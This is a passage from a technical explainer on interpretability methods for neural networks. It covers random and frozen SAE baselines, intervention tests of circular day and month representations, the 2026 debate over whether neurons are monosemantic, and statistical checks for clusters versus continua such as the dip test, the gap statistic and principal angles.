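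These results show that reconstruction is a poor guide to whether the latents are correct. They are weaker evidence of how often SAEs fail on language models, because the test is very hard. With 20 active features, the incoherence condition for a unique dictionary requires every pair of atoms to have a cosine below 1/39, or about 0.03, but random directions in 100 dimensions typically have cosines around 0.1. The test also has proportionally far more active features, 20 for 100 dimensions, than the main tests on a language model, which have 160 active latents for 2,304 dimensions.

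Those tests used layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B and SAEs with 73,728 latents. A *frozen decoder* has random atoms that never change, so only the encoder learns. A *frozen encoder* has random encoder directions, so the atoms and activation thresholds learn. A *soft-frozen decoder* starts with random atoms, each of which must keep a cosine of at least 0.8 with its starting direction. These are the results for BatchTopK SAEs:

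| SAE | Explained variance | Probing with one latent | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

The probing test measures how accurately the best single latent detects a concept such as sentiment, where guessing scores 0.50. The editing test tries to change one fact without changing others by transferring latent values between inputs. For example, the model should place Paris in Japan but still say that people there speak French. Korznikov and colleagues also had a language model describe each latent and then use the description to predict which texts activate it. The fully trained SAE scored 0.90 on this interpretability test. The paper gives the best baseline's score as 0.87 in its summary and 0.88 in its main text.

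That baseline was the soft-frozen decoder, which is not a random SAE. Its minimum cosine of 0.8 lets an atom turn by up to 37° from its starting direction, so the atom can gain a learned component of up to 0.6. Korznikov and colleagues are right that such an atom almost certainly can't align with a given feature, but it can still turn partly towards one. Their stricter limits support their case better. With a minimum cosine of 0.95, the learned component is at most 0.31, yet the editing score was still 0.68 and the probing score 0.64.

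The interpretability score depends on which texts activate a latent, and the encoder determines that. In both decoder baselines the encoder was free to learn, so a high score there shows that a latent can respond to a recognisable concept even when its atom points in a nearly random direction. This result is a serious problem for anyone who uses the atom to steer, but it does not show that recognisable latents arise without learning. The frozen encoder is a better test of that, and only about 30% of its latents scored above 0.7.

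No single baseline matched the trained SAE on everything, since the best probing score came from one baseline and the best editing score from another. Across models and layers, the trained SAEs were significantly better in 21 of 30 probing comparisons and 20 of 30 editing comparisons, with three seeds each. But the margins were small enough that a good score alone is weak evidence. Probing is especially easy to pass because someone searching tens of thousands of latents for the best one will find some that correlate with the concept by chance.

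Random encoders are also a useful comparison for claims about continuous concepts. A ReLU latent's receptive field is a half-space, so even a latent with a random direction is active on a single arc of a circle if its boundary crosses the circle, and it responds most strongly near the middle of that arc. A collection of random latents would therefore cover the circle with smooth, overlapping tiles. Someone who finds latents that each respond to a stretch of the timeline or a range of temperatures should check whether a frozen random encoder gives something similar before treating them as a discovery.

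### Untrained networks

Another baseline randomises the network instead of the SAE. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on transformers with random weights. As Gerasimov and colleagues describe the result, automatic interpretation still gave plausible descriptions of the latents. The likely reason is that an untrained transformer still gives each token its own vector, so a latent can respond to one or a few words and receive an accurate description.

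Gerasimov and colleagues repeated the test with an untrained GPT-2 and again found that latents could get high interpretability scores. But recurrence across seeds clearly distinguished the trained network from the untrained one. SAEs on the trained network kept a large group of stable latents over a wide range of cosine thresholds, while on the untrained network the stable group collapsed and most latents were unstable.

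The same measure should also detect the soft-frozen decoder. Suppose two of its atoms start at right angles to each other and to some feature, and both turn towards the feature as far as the limit allows. Each then has a cosine of 0.6 with the feature, but their cosine with each other is only 0.36, well below 0.7. The stable latents in GPT-2 must have moved much further from their random starts than this baseline permits.

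Recurrence can therefore reveal two failures that interpretability scores don't detect, at least in a small model and for whole dictionaries. It can't show which stable latents reflect categories in the network, because an SAE could also learn stable latents by dividing up a smooth scale that the trained network represents.

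## Interventions that test which structure a model uses

To find out whether a network uses the structure in a decomposition, researchers change an activation partway through the computation and record how the output changes. Steering is one such *intervention*. Another is *patching*, which replaces all or part of an activation with values from a different input.

Suppose a plot shows the weekdays evenly spaced on a circle of radius *r*. If later layers use this circle to determine the day, moving an activation from Monday's position to Tuesday's, a distance of 0.87*r*, should change the answer to "Two days from Monday is" from Wednesday to Thursday. Moving the activation the same distance out of the circle's plane should not change the answer. Without this control, a changed answer is weak evidence that the model uses the circle, because any large enough change to an activation can disrupt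 a network.

The path of an intervention matters as well as its end point. A straight line between two days three places apart on the circle passes within 0.22*r* of the centre, where the activation no longer clearly belongs to any day, so odd outputs along that line would not be evidence against a circular representation. If the days were separate categories, the answer should stay the same while the activation moves within one category's region and change at its boundary.

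### Days and months in calendar sums

Engels and colleagues ran an early and influential test of this kind in 2024. They gave models 49 prompts such as "Two days from Monday is", covering every day of the week and gaps of one to seven days, and 144 similar prompts about months. They trained a linear probe to predict a position on a circle of days or months from the leading principal components of the activation at the day or month token. They then changed the activation so that the probe's output corresponded to a different day or month, and checked whether the model's answer changed to match.

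In Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B, changing only the circular part of the activation in early layers had nearly as much effect as replacing the whole activation. Tests in Mistral with positions inside and outside the circle found that the model's answer depended mainly on the angle.

A plot alone could not have established this, because a model can have the circle without being able to do the sums. Engels and colleagues report that GPT-2 also has circles for days and months, yet it does little better than guessing on both tasks.

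The intervention locates the input to the calculation but gives little evidence about how the model does the calculation. The model might rotate around the circle by the number of months, or convert the month to a number and add. Either way, replacing August with September would make the answer one month later, so the patching result doesn't distinguish between the two methods.

Prompts that wrap past December better distinguish rotation from addition. For a model that rotates, four months after November is no harder than four months after January. Feucht and colleagues tested Llama-3.1-8B with gaps of up to 24 months. It answered every prompt correctly when the month's number plus the gap came to 12 or less, but only 55% of the others. Gaps above 12 always wrap and may be harder for other reasons, but even for gaps of 12 or less, the published figures imply an accuracy of only about 67%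 on prompts that wrap. These errors are indirect evidence, since a model could rotate badly, but they are consistent with the finding that this model computes 14 before reaching February.

### Counting characters before a line break

*When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen et al., 2025) gives the most thoroughly worked example of a language model computing with a curve. It studies how Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku predicts line breaks in text wrapped to a fixed width. The text never states the width, so the model has to infer it from earlier lines. The model also has to count the characters in the current line, although its tokens vary in length, and determine whether the next word will fit.

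A sparse dictionary represented the character count with about ten latents that together covered the length of a line, each active over its own range and overlapping with its neighbours. Averaging the activations at each character count instead gave a single curve that winds through about six dimensions. The curve has ripples, but these may come from PCA, which produces waves from almost any smoothly changing data.

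The interventions are stronger evidence than the plot. When Gurnee and colleagues replaced the part of an activation in this small subspace with the average for a different count, the model's prediction of a line break changed accordingly. They also used what they had learned about the mechanism to design inputs that disrupt it. Inserting certain character pairs into a line interfered with the attention heads that do the counting and made the model's estimate of the line's length inaccurate.

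The two descriptions differ most in how they represent the comparison between the count and the line width. Suppose, as a simplification, that both lie on one circle, with the count at angle θ*c* and the width at angle θ*w*. An attention head can rotate the count by a fixed angle δ and take the inner product with the width:

cos(θ*w* − θ*c* − δ).

This is largest when the width exceeds the count by a set amount, so a high value means the end of the line is near. The same step can also be described as a table of interactions between latents. Ten latents for the count and ten for the width give 100 pairs, and the strength of each pair's interaction depends on how far apart their ranges are. Gurnee and colleagues treat the two descriptions as complementary and regard the extra pieces as a drawback of using a dictionary. But researchers can use a dictionary to find such a family of latents before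 they know which quantity to average over.

### One subspace, many bases

Neither description of the count can fail a patching test that the other passes. Let the columns of *V* be perpendicular directions of length 1 that span the subspace. Patching changes an activation **x** towards a target **t** by adding

*VV*ᵀ(**t** − **x**).

Rotating the directions within the subspace leaves *VV*ᵀ unchanged, for the same reason that rotating the data leaves PCA codes unchanged. The model receives the same activation either way, so its outputs can't be evidence for one set of directions over another. The same is true of steering with a tiled dictionary. Moving from the fifth of 24 atoms on a circle to the sixth adds a vector, and a researcher using two principal components can add the same vector as a change in cosine and sine.

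Small pushes also can't show which set of directions a model uses, because their effects combine linearly. A small step ε along a direction **v** changes the output by approximately ε**g**·**v**, where **g** is the gradient. If **v** is a mixture of two other directions, its effect is the same mixture of their effects. Once someone has measured the effects of one complete set of directions, they can calculate the effect of any other direction without running the model again. Nearly any direction would therefore give a smooth response to a small push. The gradual shift from "freezing" to "burning" in Llama and the effects of emotion vectors on Claude's choices are evidence that the models use the subspaces involved, but they don't single out a set of parts within them.

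Removing parts one at a time gives different results for different bases, but those results don't show which basis the network uses. On the weekday circle with Monday at angle zero, deleting the sine component flattens the circle onto a line, and Tuesday lands on the same point as Sunday. Deleting one of 24 tiles damages only a narrow arc. Both predictions should hold in any network that reads the day from this plane, however it divides the plane, because the deletion itself causes the errors.

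A later step could favour particular axes by treating them differently from the rest, for example by applying a threshold to only one direction. Finding such a step requires studying the weights and units that take the activation as input.

### Simplified models on new data

A more drastic intervention replaces a model's internal representations with a simplified version throughout and checks whether the model still behaves the same. Kitouni and colleagues did this by keeping only the first few principal components of their nuclear-physics network. If the behaviour stays the same, the network may use those components, but the result doesn't prove it.

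Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2023), in *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*, tested that inference on small transformers. In one task, the model had to predict which bracket closes next in strings of nested brackets of several types. They simplified the vectors that the attention heads compare, either by keeping only the leading dimensions or by replacing each vector with the centre of its cluster. They then compared the simplified model with the original on strings like those in training and on strings that differed systematically, such as more deeply nested ones.

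The simplified versions matched the original model well on familiar data but less well on new data. Sometimes the original generalised and the simplified version failed. Sometimes the simplified version generalised better, which is just as much a failure if the aim is to describe the original. There were also gaps between the original and simplified versions on a second task, code completion.

The methods' constraints suggest how this can happen. If the training strings rarely nest deeply, a direction that separates the deepest levels has little variance in the sample, and PCA discards it. K-means has no centre for a depth absent from the sample, so it assigns that depth to the nearest existing centre. A simplification can also drop a quirk that the original model relies on in unfamiliar cases.

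These experiments used small models on controlled tasks, so they provide little evidence about how large the gap would be in a current language model. They do show that two mechanisms can agree closely on one distribution and diverge on another, so the reliability of a replacement test is limited by the range of inputs it uses.

### The dispute over neurons

Unlike the axes of the residual stream, the axes inside an MLP are not arbitrary, because the network applies a nonlinear function to each neuron's value separately. Rotating the values before that step would change what the network computes. If any basis deserves special treatment, it is probably the neuron basis. The usual objection has been that neurons are polysemantic because of superposition.

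On 15 October 2026, Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire disputed both parts of this objection. In his essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, he argues that the field misread its main examples. One was a neuron in the image classifier InceptionV1 that responds to cat faces and the fronts of cars. Cammarata now thinks it detects V shapes. IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher Who Helped Prove AI* adds that V-shaped flames also activate it, while rounded shapes lower its activation.

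He proposes *recursive generalisation* as the explanation for most of the remaining mixtures. During training, a neuron first detects one pattern, then adds others related to those it already detects. One language-model neuron first detected "iy", then "diy", and later "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy".

The headline figures come from different measurements:

| Measurement | Model | What counted | Result |
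|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI project, 2023 | GPT-2 XL | A description that predicts the neuron's activations well | 1.7% of neurons |
| New analysis, 2026 | GPT-2 XL | One main meaning | About 70% of 500 sampled neurons |
| Preliminary audit, 2026 | Qwen3-32B | One main job | About 90% of neuron poles |

The middle row comes from the Hindustan Times. A *pole* is the positive or negative side of a neuron's activation, so a neuron that takes large values of both signs has two. In the Qwen audit, another 7% of poles had two related functions, and Cammarata did not yet understand the remaining 2–4%.

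The 1.7% and 70% figures come from the same model, so a difference between models can't account for the increase. The tools improved a great deal, since researchers can now have AI agents run experiments on a neuron instead of asking a model to label a list of excerpts, but the criterion also changed. *Language Models Can Explain Neurons in Language Models* (2023) reached 1.7% by counting neurons whose description let GPT-4 predict their activations with a score of at least 0.7, which corresponds to about half of the variance. A neuron can have one main meaning and still fail that test, for example because the description is right about the topic but wrong about how strongly each word activates the neuron. Running the new tools under the old criterion would show how much each change contributed. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, also warns that the 1.7% and 90% figures are not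 directly comparable.

The 70% and 90% figures come from different models, and chance in the sample of 500 accounts for only about four percentage points either way. The unit also changes from neurons to poles, which can raise the share by itself. For example, suppose feature A raises two neurons, while an unrelated feature B raises the first and lowers the second. Neither neuron has a single meaning, but the second neuron's positive pole responds only to A and its negative pole only to B, so two of the three poles in use have a single meaning.

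This example has no superposition, because the two features lie at right angles and there are as many neurons as features. The features are just not aligned with the neurons. *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* makes the general point that neurons can look mixed whenever the readable basis differs from the neuron basis. Evidence that superposition is rare would therefore not by itself show that neurons are the right parts, and Cammarata also needs the separate evidence that most neurons are readable.

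Cammarata's image experiments provide the clearest evidence that the model itself affects how interpretable its neurons are. When he retrained the original InceptionV1 architecture, its deep layers were still hard to interpret. When he added later architectural improvements without changing the model's size or training data, 99–100% of neurons in the last layer were easy to interpret. He also trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes. If superposition were the main response to a shortage of neurons, individual neurons in the small versions should respond to unrelated things. Cammarata reports that they instead covered broader concepts, such as one neuron for many kinds of car. This is a good test of the theory, though it concerns image classifiers and relies on judgements of what is related.

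Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability work at Google DeepMind, objects to those judgements. According to IBTimes UK, he found the work interesting but "not a significant update to the big picture of interpretability". He thinks the essay's standard for a single meaning is too loose, and several of its examples still look polysemantic to him.

The V-shape reading is fairly safe from this objection because it makes predictions about pictures that nobody had in mind when proposing it. The objection applies more strongly to the "do it yourself" neuron. Each link in the chain is reasonable, but if any chain of reasonable links counts as one job, few neurons could fail to have one job. Cammarata acknowledges that the share depends on what one views as "one thing" and on how weak an activation must be to be ignored. One neuron, for instance, activates strongly for the *Titanic* and more weakly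 for other voyages and steam engines. He would rather ask why things share a neuron than settle on a score.

A companion paper, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), used interventions rather than labels to make the argument. It grouped a neuron's activations by their role in the network, tracing which earlier neurons cause them and which later ones use them. In Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, most neurons had a single role or one that far outweighed the rest. Tigges and colleagues accept that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic.

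This model is a mixture of experts, which routes each token through a few of its many MLP blocks. Setting the weakest 92.2% of the neuron activations in those blocks to zero raised the model's loss by only 2.9%. That supports ignoring weak activations, at least on average, but it doesn't show that each surviving neuron has a single meaning, since a polysemantic neuron can also be silent most of the time. Arora, Wu and colleagues likewise found in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that MLP neurons are as sparse a basis as SAEs. This makes neurons a practical alternative for tracing circuits, but it doesn't establish what they mean.

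The tests of the descriptions give more direct evidence about meaning. Given a neuron's description, a language model could tell with 95% accuracy whether a passage or a piece of random text would activate the neuron. This comparison is fairly easy, since a rough idea of the topic may be enough. In a harder test, Tigges and colleagues removed a neuron and substituted activations simulated from its description, which recovered 73% of the recoverable damage. They could also write text that activated neurons more strongly than anything in a sample of 10 billion tokens. Both results are hard to get from a vague description. However, the simulation result applies only to strong activations, and a short description could still list two unrelated functions.

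The sparsity figure may not carry over to other models. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026), an unreviewed post, measured how many neurons each of 23 open models had to keep per token to limit the rise in loss to the same 2.9%. In Gemma 3, a family without mixture-of-experts layers, the share fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, still well above the 7.8% that Tigges and colleagues kept. But the largest model has roughly 35 times as many neurons as the smallest, so the number used per token rose about twentyfold. Larger models may therefore take more work to explain on any one input, even if their neurons are cleaner.

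Average loss has the same weakness here as in Friedman and colleagues' experiments, because it mostly reflects ordinary text. testingthewaters (2026), in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, recalls that one purpose of reverse-engineering models was to anticipate problems before they appear in use, which makes the choice of test prompts important. The Hindustan Times reports Nanda's related worry about completeness. A neuron that recognises pointed objects might do something quite different in combination with another. If an output depends on the product of two activations, removing either neuron has no effect on any input where the other's activation is zero, so a survey of single neurons can miss the combination.

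Readable neurons would not rule out continuous structure either. Goodfire also published *the world inside neural networks*, which calls the evidence for curved structure "abundant and undeniable" and lists circles for days and months and smooth curves for years and for position in a line. The two claims are compatible because the curves are shapes in activation space and neurons can read from them. For example, a neuron active only for years between 1900 and 1920 has a single function by Cammarata's standard, and several such neurons with overlapping ranges could cover a century.

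## How to check a finding against the choice of method

A researcher who has found a continuum or a set of categories in a model's activations can use eight steps to check how much the finding depends on the method. For each step, the table gives the result that would count against the finding.

| Step | Result that counts against the finding | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| 1. State the claim | No possible result could contradict it | None |
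| 2. Repeat with a method of the opposite bias | The pattern disappears although the fit is as good | Low, unless the rival is an SAE |
| 3. Run the same pipeline on surrogate data | Data without the claimed structure give the same pattern | The original cost again for each surrogate |
| 4. Test for gaps | For a continuum, a gap; for categories, no gap (weaker evidence) | Low |
| 5. Compare subspaces | Runs agree no better than random subspaces would | Low |
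| 6. Vary seed, size, preprocessing and layer | The pattern holds in only a few settings | Low for PCA and k-means, high for SAEs |
| 7. Intervene | The output doesn't change as predicted, or a random change does as much | Many runs of the model, but no training |
| 8. Report every run | Most runs disagree with the one in the headline | None |

Checking SAEs takes the most compute, because every new seed, dictionary size or surrogate dataset means training another SAE. It makes sense to test preprocessing and layers with PCA and k-means first, then retrain SAEs only for the settings that still matter.

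### A claim that could fail, and a rival method

The claim "The model has a weekday ring" is hard to refute, and it becomes much easier to refute when restated as "At layer 10, activations halfway between two days are as common as activations close to one day". The second version names a layer and concerns the distribution of activations, not a single component or the model's behaviour. It also makes clear that the test needs individual activations rather than an average for each day.

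The next step is to repeat the analysis with a method that favours the opposite answer, such as PCA for a finding from k-means. The two methods should have the same number of components or the same explained variance, but either kind of matching can mislead. For example, a comparison at two components can't distinguish points spread evenly around a circle from seven tight clumps spaced evenly around it. Two PCA components explain all the variance in both cases, while two k-means groups explain 41% for the even spread and 42% for the clumps, so the continuous description looks better even when the data are clumped. With seven groups, k-means explains 93% of the variance for the even spread and nearly 100% for the clumps. It is therefore safer to compare the methods over a range of sizes than at one matched size.

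### Surrogate data

*Surrogate data* are artificial data that match the real activations in some respects but lack the structure being tested for. Two kinds of surrogate are useful for almost any claim, and both have the same covariance matrix as the real activations.

The first dataset is a single Gaussian cloud, which has no groups. To make it, a researcher draws independent Gaussian numbers and multiplies them by a square root of the covariance matrix. The second dataset is a mixture of groups. The researcher chooses the groups' centres, subtracts the covariance of the centres from the total covariance, and uses the remainder as the covariance within each group. The remainder can't include negative variances, which limits how far apart the centres can be.

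Both surrogates then go through the whole pipeline, including any centring, scaling or shift to non-negative values. If the single cloud gives groups that are as stable as the reported ones and explain as much variance, the reported groups are not evidence of categories. A reported continuum is not evidence against categories if the mixture also looks like a continuum after the analysis. PCA components and their variances can't provide evidence either for or against categories, because all three datasets have the same covariance, apart from sampling error.

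Testing the mixture with its centres at several distances shows the smallest separation that the pipeline detects. A claim about a ring needs one more surrogate, an evenly filled ring, because neither a cloud nor a set of clumps has that shape.

### Real groups without a gap

Real categories don't always leave a gap between them in the data. If two equally common groups are each Gaussian along an axis with standard deviation σ, their combined distribution has two peaks only if their centres are more than 2σ apart. *Is Human Height Bimodal?* (Schilling, Watkins and Watkins, 2002) gives a short proof. A Gaussian curve bends downwards within σ of its centre and upwards further out. If the centres are more than 2σ apart, both curves bend upwards at the midpoint, so their sum has a valley there. If the centres are closer, both curves bend downwards at the midpoint, so their sum has a peak there.

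The distribution of human height has one peak, although it is the classic textbook example of a distribution with two. In the American survey that Schilling and colleagues used, the averages for young men and women were 5.2 inches apart, with standard deviations of 2.92 and 2.75 inches, and that gap is too small to produce two peaks. Groups of unequal size need to be further apart. With a 30:70 split and equal spreads, the averages must differ by about 2.7σ before two peaks appear. Small samples can also show two peaks within a single group. A 1914 photograph of 175 students lined up by height seems to show two, although all the students were men.

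At a separation of 1.8σ, the groups are real but their combined distribution has a single peak, and even the best dividing line puts 18% of points in the wrong group. At 4σ, the density at the midpoint is 27% of its value at the peaks, and the best line puts 2.3% of points in the wrong group.

### The dip test

Hartigan and Hartigan (1985), in *The Dip Test of Unimodality*, introduced a test for more than one peak. Let *F*(*x*) be the share of points at or below *x*. The *dip* is the largest difference between *F* and the equivalent curve *G* for the closest distribution with one peak:

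dip = min over one-peaked *G* of max over *x* of |*F*(*x*) − *G*(*x*)|.

The dip test compares the data's dip with the dips of uniform samples of the same size. The uniform distribution is the flattest one-peaked distribution, so its samples tend to give the largest dips by chance. For *n* points, the usual 5% threshold is a little under 0.5/√*n*.

When two groups are 1.8σ apart, their mixture has only one peak, so the true dip is zero and the test will never reveal the groups, even with more data. At 4σ, the dip is about 0.046, three times the threshold for 1,000 points. At separations in between, detection depends on the sample. At 3σ, for example, the dip is about 0.017, which the test can just detect with 1,000 points but can't with 100. That fits an example Maechler supplies with a software package for the test, in which two groups of 50 points 3σ apart usually don't give a significant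 result.

The test also wrongly indicates categories when the data lie on a curve. If points are spread evenly around a circle, their positions along any one axis pile up at the two ends, and the dip is about 0.06. A continuous ring therefore fails the test more clearly than two groups 4σ apart. Researchers should instead test the points' angles around the ring, using a method designed for circular data.

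Activations have thousands of dimensions and the dip test works on one, so the analyst has to choose a direction to test. Choosing it by clustering the same data is circular. *Post-clustering difference testing* (2022) warns that the clustering step can itself produce separate peaks, although it can't produce a continuum between two clusters. *Rank-transformed subsampling* (2023) describes how to avoid this by clustering one random half of the data to find a direction, then running the dip test on the other half along that direction. This works only if the clustering finds the right direction. In the earlier example where two wide Gaussian coordinates hid a narrow gap, k-means would pick one of the wide coordinates, and the dip test would correctly find a single peak along it but miss the gap.

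Another option is to test many directions, such as the first 50 principal components, with a stricter threshold to allow for the number of tests. *Feature Selection For High-Dimensional Clustering* (2014) applies this approach to the original coordinates.

A third approach avoids directions by applying the dip test to the distances from each point to all the others, as *The UU-test for Statistical Modeling of Unimodal Data* (2020) describes. But in many dimensions, these distances can fail to reveal even clear groups. If two groups are 4σ apart along one axis and vary by σ along 1,000 others, belonging to the other group adds about 16σ² to a squared distance that varies by about 77σ², so the distances have no second peak. All three approaches are still safer than looking for gaps in a t-SNE plot, because Bergam and colleagues proved that strongly separated and barely separated data can produce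 the same plot.

### The gap statistic

The gap statistic, from Tibshirani, Walther and Hastie (2001), in *Estimating the number of clusters in a data set*, estimates how many groups there are. Let *Wₖ* be the sum of squared distances from the points to their group averages after clustering into *k* groups. More groups always reduce it, so the statistic compares it with *Wₖ*\*, the same quantity for reference data without groups:

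Gap(*k*) = average of log *Wₖ*\* − log *Wₖ*.

The reference data usually fill a box evenly across the range of the real data along their principal components. The estimated number of clusters is the smallest *k* for which Gap(*k*) is at least Gap(*k* + 1) minus an allowance for simulation error. Since *k* can be 1, the method can indicate that the data have no separate groups, which k-means alone never does.

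Along one axis, cutting a uniform distribution in half reduces *W* by a factor of 4, so two groups explain 75% of the variance. Two groups therefore pass the gap statistic only if they explain clearly more than 75%. The threshold is lower for the single-Gaussian surrogate, because the two halves of a Gaussian explain 64%.

| | Centres 1.8σ apart | Centres 4σ apart |
|---|---|---|
| Peaks in the true distribution | One | Two |
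| Dip test, 1,000 points | No sign of a second peak | More than one peak |
| Variance explained by two k-means groups | 67% | 81% |
| Comparison with the single Gaussian (64%) | Slightly higher | Much higher |
| Gap statistic (needs more than 75%) | One group | Two groups |

With 1,000 points, chance moves the Gaussian figure by only about one percentage point, so the surrogate comparison detects a real difference at 1.8σ. The difference shows only that the data are flatter than a Gaussian. A uniform distribution, which has no groups, would score even higher. Comparing a one-Gaussian fit with a two-Gaussian fit has the same weakness, because two Gaussians also fit a flat-topped continuum better than one does. Interpreting the data at 1.8σ as two groups requires either an assumption about the shape of each group or labels from outside the activations.

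The gap statistic is less sensitive here than the dip test. It needs a separation of just over 3σ along this axis, whereas the dip test can detect any separation above 2σ, given enough data.

The gap statistic has other weaknesses. *A comparison of Gap statistic definitions with and without logarithm function* (Mohajer, Englmeier and Schmid, 2011) reports a test on two generated groups 5σ apart, where the statistic detected only one group when the larger had more than about six times as many points as the smaller. In one of the paper's tests with 100 dimensions, Gap(*k*) kept rising with *k*, so the rule never selected a number of groups. The paper also cites earlier work that found that the statistic tends to overestimate the number of groups.

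A ring also causes false alarms here. Splitting points into two groups reduces *W* by a factor of 1.68 when they are spread evenly around a circle, but by only 1.60 when they evenly fill the square around it. With a large sample, the statistic is therefore higher for two groups than for one, even though the ring has no separate groups.

The size of the gap statistic is not a reliable measure of separation either. Merigo, Anfossi and Chicco (2026), in *The Gap Statistic can be misleading*, placed points around the edges of two separate squares and got a value of −0.40 for two groups. Points on the edge of a square are further apart than points spread through it, which raises *Wₖ* however far apart the squares are. A negative value therefore does not necessarily mean that the groups overlap, though Tibshirani and colleagues' rule depends on how the values compare across *k*, not on their sign.

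A paper that uses the gap statistic should also say which version it used, because software can differ from the original method. According to R Documentation's *Gap Statistic for Estimating the Number of Clusters*, a common implementation by default uses plain distances instead of squared ones and a different stopping rule from the original.

### Comparing subspaces

Two runs may find the same plane but describe it with different axes. *Principal angles* measure how close two subspaces are without depending on the axes. The first is the smallest angle between a direction in one subspace and a direction in the other. The next is the smallest angle among directions perpendicular to that first pair, and so on. If the columns of *U* are perpendicular unit vectors that span one subspace, and the columns of *V* are the same for the other, the cosines of the principal angles are the singular values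 of *U*ᵀ*V*.

Suppose two analyses of a weekday ring return axes that span the same plane but are rotated by 45° within it. Both principal angles between the planes are zero, so the planes are identical. Matching single axes gives a best cosine of only 0.71, which understates the agreement. If both principal angles were close to 90°, the analyses would have found different planes, and a ring in both plots would not be evidence of one shared ring.

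Large subspaces overlap by chance. For two random *k*-dimensional subspaces of a *d*-dimensional space, the average squared cosine of the principal angles is *k*/*d*. This is about 0.0005 for two planes in 4,096 dimensions, but 0.63 for two 480-dimensional subspaces of a 768-dimensional space, where at least 192 of the angles must be zero. The unstable SAE atoms in GPT-2 spread over about 480 directions, so a claim that their subspace recurs needs a comparison with random subspaces of the same size. Principal angles also don't measure how the data are arranged within a subspace, since a ring and seven clumps can lie in the same plane.

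### Other settings, interventions and the full record

A finding should also survive reasonable changes to the analysis. For an SAE, researchers can vary the seed and the dictionary size, and use frozen or random versions as a baseline. For any method, they can vary the layer, the tokens they average and the preprocessing. Subtracting the effect of the preceding words turned overlapping weekday groups into separate ones, so reporting only one version would have hidden the most important choice.

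An intervention then tests whether the model uses the structure. The intervention should move an activation in small steps between real examples, at several layers, and its effects should be compared with those of random changes of the same size.

Running all these variations raises the chance that some combination will look good by luck. If a researcher runs 20 independent analyses with a 5% significance threshold and no real effect exists, the chance of at least one false positive is 64%. A table of every run, including failures, lets readers compare the main result with the rest. Choosing the main analysis before seeing the data also helps, because the researcher can't then pick whichever analysis gave the best result.

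### Numerals in six language models

Sometimes a researcher can skip decomposition and compare a continuous and a categorical account of the distances between activations. *Categorical Perception in Large Language Model Hidden States* (Cacioli, 2026) did this with numerals in six open models of 3.8 to 9.2 billion parameters. In psychology, categorical perception means that people tell two stimuli apart more easily when a category boundary lies between them.

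Cacioli placed the numbers 4 to 20 in sentences such as "Approximately {N} cases were observed", averaged the activations for each number over four sentences, and measured the distance between every two averages. The continuous account predicts a distance of

|log *x* − log *y*|,

which shrinks the steps between larger numbers. The other account adds 1 if one number has a single digit and the other has two. Cacioli scored each by its rank correlation with the measured distances.

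The added 1 is a strong assumption. The largest log-distance between two numbers on the same side of the boundary is 0.81, for 4 and 9, while the boosted distance between 9 and 10 is 1.11. The boosted account therefore predicts that 9 is further from 10 than from 4. Because the correlations use only ranks, any boost above about 0.71 would get the same score, so they don't measure the size of the boost.

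The boosted account did better in all six models, at every layer in the main analysis. The average gain was small, between 0.023 and 0.087, and log-distance alone reached a correlation of 0.92 in Llama-3-8B-Instruct. In a separate measurement, the step from 9 to 10 was 1.4 to 2.3 times the average of the other steps. When Cacioli put the boundary at 15, where the number of digits doesn't change, log-distance alone did better in every model. The numerals therefore seem to lie on a continuous scale with one unusually wide step, though we can't tell from averages whether that step contains a gap.

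At the boundary between 99 and 100, the gain was much larger, from 0.16 to 0.48. Cacioli attributes this to a bigger change in format. But the numbers used there ran only from 70 to 130, and log-distance alone fitted them poorly, with best correlations of 0.14 to 0.44. That left more room for improvement, so the larger gain does not necessarily mean a wider step.

Tokenisation may explain part of the effect, but an extra token is not necessary for it. Going from 9 to 10 adds a token in Gemma, Qwen, Mistral and Phi. In the two Llama models, "9" and "10" are single tokens, yet the boosted account still did better. Cacioli concludes that tokenisation amplifies the effect, but the evidence for that is mixed. The Llama models had the smallest gains at 10 but the second and third largest at 100, even though Llama 3 models can also fit "100" into one token.

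Cacioli concludes more broadly that the format of the input is enough to produce the wide step, without any knowledge of categories. The Llama result fits this less well than it seems to, because a model that receives "10" as a single token gets an arbitrary ID that doesn't show how many characters the token has. The model must have learned from text that 10 differs from 9, perhaps because people use one-digit and two-digit numbers differently.

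The main contrast was temperature. Adding a boost at the boundary between cold and hot, about 22°C, made the fit worse in all six models. Cacioli had registered the opposite prediction before collecting data, then treated the failed prediction as support for the format explanation. Readers can see this because the paper lists the outcome of every registered hypothesis, including four that the data could not test. The contrast is weaker than it looks because "hot" and "cold" have no sharp boundary, as Cacioli acknowledges, and because a scale from −20 to 100 includes a minus sign and changes in the number of digits, which could obscure a small effect at 22.

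Another control used 17 made-up words. When the prompt gave them an order, a boost at the position corresponding to 10 improved the fit by 0.004 to 0.017, although there was no boundary there. In Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Qwen, this was about half the gain for real numbers. The comparison is rough, because the fit for the made-up words used differences in rank instead of logs, but it suggests that gains of one or two hundredths are not evidence of a boundary.

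The choice of layer mattered most in the intervention, which Cacioli ran only on Llama-3-8B-Instruct. Adding a direction that separates one-digit from two-digit numbers changed the model's confidence about which of two numbers is larger by 0.62 at layer 5, compared with 0.009 for random directions. At layer 16, where the wide step was much clearer, the change was only 0.018. Someone who intervened only at layer 16, because the pattern looked best there, would have concluded that the model hardly uses it.

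### When the methods still disagree

If two methods find the same subspace but divide it differently, a researcher can report the subspace without claiming that either division is correct. Knowing the subspace may be enough for steering, because the effect of steering doesn't depend on how the subspace is divided.

If they disagree about the shape, they may be describing different coordinates, such as distance from the centre and angle in the weekday ring.

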